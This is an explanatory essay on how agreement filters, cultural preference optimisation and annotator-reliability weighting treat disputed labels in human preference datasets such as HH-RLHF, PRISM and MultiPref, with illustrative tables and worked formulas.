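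The ten-model ensemble rejected 25% of HH-RLHF's training labels, and a majority of the public committee rejected 26%. This similarity is not enough to support the usual filters, because two groups of the same size can contain different comparisons. If 250 of 1,000 labels are wrong, a filter that removes 250 at random will remove only about 62 of the wrong ones, while a filter that makes no mistakes will remove all 250.

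Nor does the 25% describe HH-RLHF as a whole. One account of the study calls the sample random, but a fuller one explains that the researchers took 40 comparisons from each of four groups, according to how many of the eight models accepted the label. The last column below contains invented figures that average 25% over the sample:

| Models that accept the label | Share of HH-RLHF | Share of the sample | Labels contradicted by readers (invented) |
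|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 25% | 55% |
| 1 to 3 | 19% | 25% | 25% |
| 4 to 7 | 37% | 25% | 12.5% |
| All 8 | 37% | 25% | 7.5% |

Labels that every model rejected are more than three times as common in the sample as in the whole dataset. The readers contradicted labels less often as more models accepted them, so, apart from sampling error, the share of labels they would contradict in the whole dataset must be below 25%. With the invented figures, it would be 16%. Removing every label that fewer than four models accept would then take out 26% of the data. Readers would contradict only a third of the removed labels, and nearly half of all the contradicted labels would remain.

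Yeh and colleagues also sorted the readers' explanations by cause:

| Cause | All models and the readers opposed the label | Readers found both responses bad | Readers disagreed with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear labelling mistake | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Question of personal taste | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Same criteria, different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
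| Harmful advice in both responses | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Clear mistakes were common where every model had rejected the label. For example, when a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, the annotator preferred a response that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys. Where the readers disagreed with each other, there were almost no mistakes, and taste, criteria and thresholds accounted for 94% of those cases. When one user asked for things to do in San Diego, one response mentioned the zoo and the other mentioned shopping. When another asked for help with laundry, one response gave advice immediately and the other asked more questions about how the user washed clothes.

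Many of the labels that every model in the committee rejects are slips, but a majority vote also removes many labels that are not. Nearly three quarters of the labels it removes are ones that one to three models accept. In the helpfulness data, many of these labels reflected questions of taste or differences over criteria. In the harmlessness data, many were for pairs of bad responses, where neither label is much use.

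Yeh and colleagues built a cleaning method around these differences. It flips the labels that every model rejects, removes comparisons with one to three votes from the harmlessness data, and keeps such comparisons in the helpfulness data. This removes about 8% of the dataset. GPT-4o compared a language model trained on the cleaned data with one trained on the original data, and judged that the first won or tied on 77% of 100 prompts. This test is too small to show whether keeping the questions of taste in the helpfulness data helped.

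### Keeping the labels that a general model rejects

Instead of sparing some of the rejected labels, a developer can look for them deliberately. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* does this to train reward models for particular countries. The method has four steps:

1. Score the comparisons labelled by people in one country with a general reward model.
2. Keep a comparison only if the general model gives its label a probability below a threshold τ.
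3. Give each remaining comparison the weight min(e^(m/β), 1), where m is its margin under the general model and β is a constant.
4. Fine-tune the general model on the weighted comparisons.

With τ = 0.5, the second step keeps only labels that the general model rejects. The tuned version uses τ = 0.7, which also keeps labels that the general model accepts by a margin of less than 0.85.

The third step partly reverses the second. With β = 1, a label with a margin of −1 has a weight of 0.37, and one with a margin of −4 has only 0.02. The paper's reasoning is that the more strongly a label conflicts with the general model, the more likely it is to be a mistake or an extreme view. The method therefore also filters by agreement, and it learns mainly from labels that conflict only mildly with the general model.

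The data come from PRISM, in which people from many countries talked to language models, often about controversial subjects, and scored the responses. The paper covers Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. It leaves out the United States and Britain because it treats their participants as representing majority opinion. The table gives average accuracy on new comparisons from these seven countries, using two general models.

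| Training | OpenAssistant | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the general model | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| All of a country's comparisons | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| Filter only | 46.9% | 39.1% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 63.0% |
| Filter and weighting | 62.7% | 61.4% |
| Filter and weighting, tuned | 63.4% | 61.8% |

Models trained on the filtered labels without weighting did worse than chance. So did models trained on the lowest tenths of HH-RLHF, probably for the same reason.

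The complete method raised accuracy slightly with OpenAssistant and lowered it slightly with Tülu 3. Its clearer benefit is that it needs less data, since the filter kept only about half of the comparisons with OpenAssistant and about a third with Tülu 3. In a separate test with OpenAssistant, the filter kept 58% of the comparisons and the model reached 63.7% accuracy, against 60.3% with a random selection of the same size and the same weighting. So the rejected labels contained useful information. However, the researchers seem to have chosen τ and β using the same comparisons on which they report accuracy, which would exaggerate the gains.

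The paper also compared four of the OpenAssistant models with national surveys. The average similarity between the models' scores for the possible answers and the shares of people who chose them was 90%, compared with 83% for the general model. The researchers picked these four countries because the method had already worked best there.

It isn't clear how much of this disagreement is cultural. In one example from *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization*, a participant in Chile scored two answers about cheating in exams 94 and 93, nearly a tie. A South African participant preferred an answer that gave the number of countries with the death penalty to one that called a precise number difficult to provide, but plenty of people elsewhere would also prefer the direct answer. One of the most extreme disagreements involved a response about slicing a cheesecake that ran on into computer code.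 The paper explicitly doesn't claim that the labels it keeps express authentic cultural values.

### Whose labels would a filter remove?

The general models' accuracy by country gives some indirect evidence about whose labels a filter would remove. If a developer used one of these models as a filter and dropped every negative margin, the share of test labels removed would be one minus its accuracy:

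| Country | Rejected by OpenAssistant | Rejected by Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 48% | 48% |
| Chile | 45% | 36% |
| New Zealand | 43% | 38% |
| Australia | 40% | 34% |
| Canada | 40% | 31% |
| Israel | 37% | 37% |
| South Africa | 36% | 37% |

Tülu 3 would remove nearly half of the labels from Mexico but less than a third of those from Canada. This difference is weak evidence of bias, because the published percentages imply that the test set had only 122 comparisons from Mexico. Those may come from a few people, since the paper includes countries with little more than 20 participants and sets aside 15% of participants for testing. Participants also chose their own subjects, so the rates may differ because people in different countries asked about different things. Both models would remove the largest share of labels from Mexico, but they rank the other countries quite differently. The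 table also has no figures for the United States and Britain, so it doesn't show whether people from those countries would lose fewer labels.

Nationality seems to explain only a small part of the rejections. When the researchers fine-tuned OpenAssistant on all of a country's comparisons, the average rejection rate fell from 41% to 38%. The remaining rejections may reflect individual tastes, near-ties or mistakes. A country's data may also have been too limited for the model to learn from.

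Neither Yeh and Li nor Skywork's researchers report whose labels their filters removed. PRISM records participants' country, age and gender, so a developer could apply a filter to it and count how many labels are removed from each group. The developer would need to account for differences in prompts, because a filter may remove more labels from people who ask about politics than from people who ask about cooking.

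### When dissent is careless

There is still a good case for distrusting some dissenting votes. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, point out that standard training treats a vote of 3 to 2 like one of 5 to 0, although annotators vary in attention and expertise. They use each annotator's record across many comparisons to decide how far to trust that person.

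The method assumes that each comparison has a hidden true preference, which can be for either response or a tie. It estimates the true preferences from the votes, giving more weight to reliable annotators, then uses those estimates to update each annotator's reliability, and repeats the two steps. An annotator's final score is the probability that the annotator gives the right answer, averaged over the three kinds of true preference. Huang and colleagues drop the comparisons that come out as ties.

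They then weight the rest by how far reliable annotators agree. If P is the reliability-weighted share of votes for one response, ignoring ties, the weight is

weight = ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1), where s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

The constant λ sets how sharply the weight rises with agreement. With λ = 1 and five equally reliable annotators, a 5 to 0 vote has a weight of 0.88, a 4 to 1 vote has 0.64 and a 3 to 2 vote has 0.51. Divided comparisons lose influence but stay in the data, whereas an agreement filter would remove them. However, training uses only the estimated true preference, so votes for the other side aren't kept as labels.

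An annotator's record can reveal someone who clicks at random, but it may also count against someone with unusual tastes. Suppose, ignoring ties, that a careful annotator sincerely disagrees with the majority on 40% of comparisons. An annotator who answers at random on 80% of comparisons and gives the majority's answer on the rest would have the same 60% agreement rate, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Huang and colleagues write that the hidden preference isn't meant to impose a single objectively correct answer, but their reliability score still measures agreement with that preference.

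The pattern of dissent could help tell these two annotators apart. Someone who likes brevity will dissent mostly when the popular answer is long, whereas someone who clicks at random will dissent on all kinds of comparisons. Showing people some comparisons twice would also help, because a careful annotator should usually give the same answer again. Both checks require a dataset that records who gave each label. In MultiPref, 189 people labelled about 225 comparisons each, which may be enough to reveal a strong preference for short answers. HelpSteer2's roughly 1,000 annotators labelled only about 75 each.

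### When a model needs a single answer

Another argument for filtering is that a language model has to give some answer, even when its users would disagree about the best one. Choosing the response that most people prefer is a reasonable policy, and the minority's votes may have little effect on what the model writes. Suppose people split 60 to 40 and direct preference optimisation fits this split exactly. The implicit reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. With β = 0.1, a common setting, training multiplies the odds of the popular response by e^(0.41/0.1), or about 58. A model that was equally likely to give either response before training would then give the popular one 98% of the time, even though no minority votes were removed.

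If so, filtering out the minority also gains little, and it removes information a developer may need to choose a policy. Zhang and colleagues describe developers who decide in advance how a model should behave when people disagree. The model might refuse whenever any user would think it should, or ask for clarification when a prompt is unclear. These policies can differ from the majority's choice. If three annotators want an answer to a risky question and one wants a refusal, a cautious developer needs to know about the vote for refusal, which an agreement filter would probably delete.

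Evaluation by language models could hide the loss. On MultiPref, a language model used as a judge picked a winner in 74% of diverging comparisons, almost the same as the 73% for agreed preferences. Where people were divided between an answer and a refusal, the judge chose the answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Zhang and colleagues also examined the 50 most divisive prompts they found in WildBench, a test built from real users' requests. On the 21 prompts where only some responses complied, the test's own judge always preferred a response that did. If a filter removed the votes for refusal, the resulting model could therefore score better with such a judge, even if the developer had wanted a cautious model.
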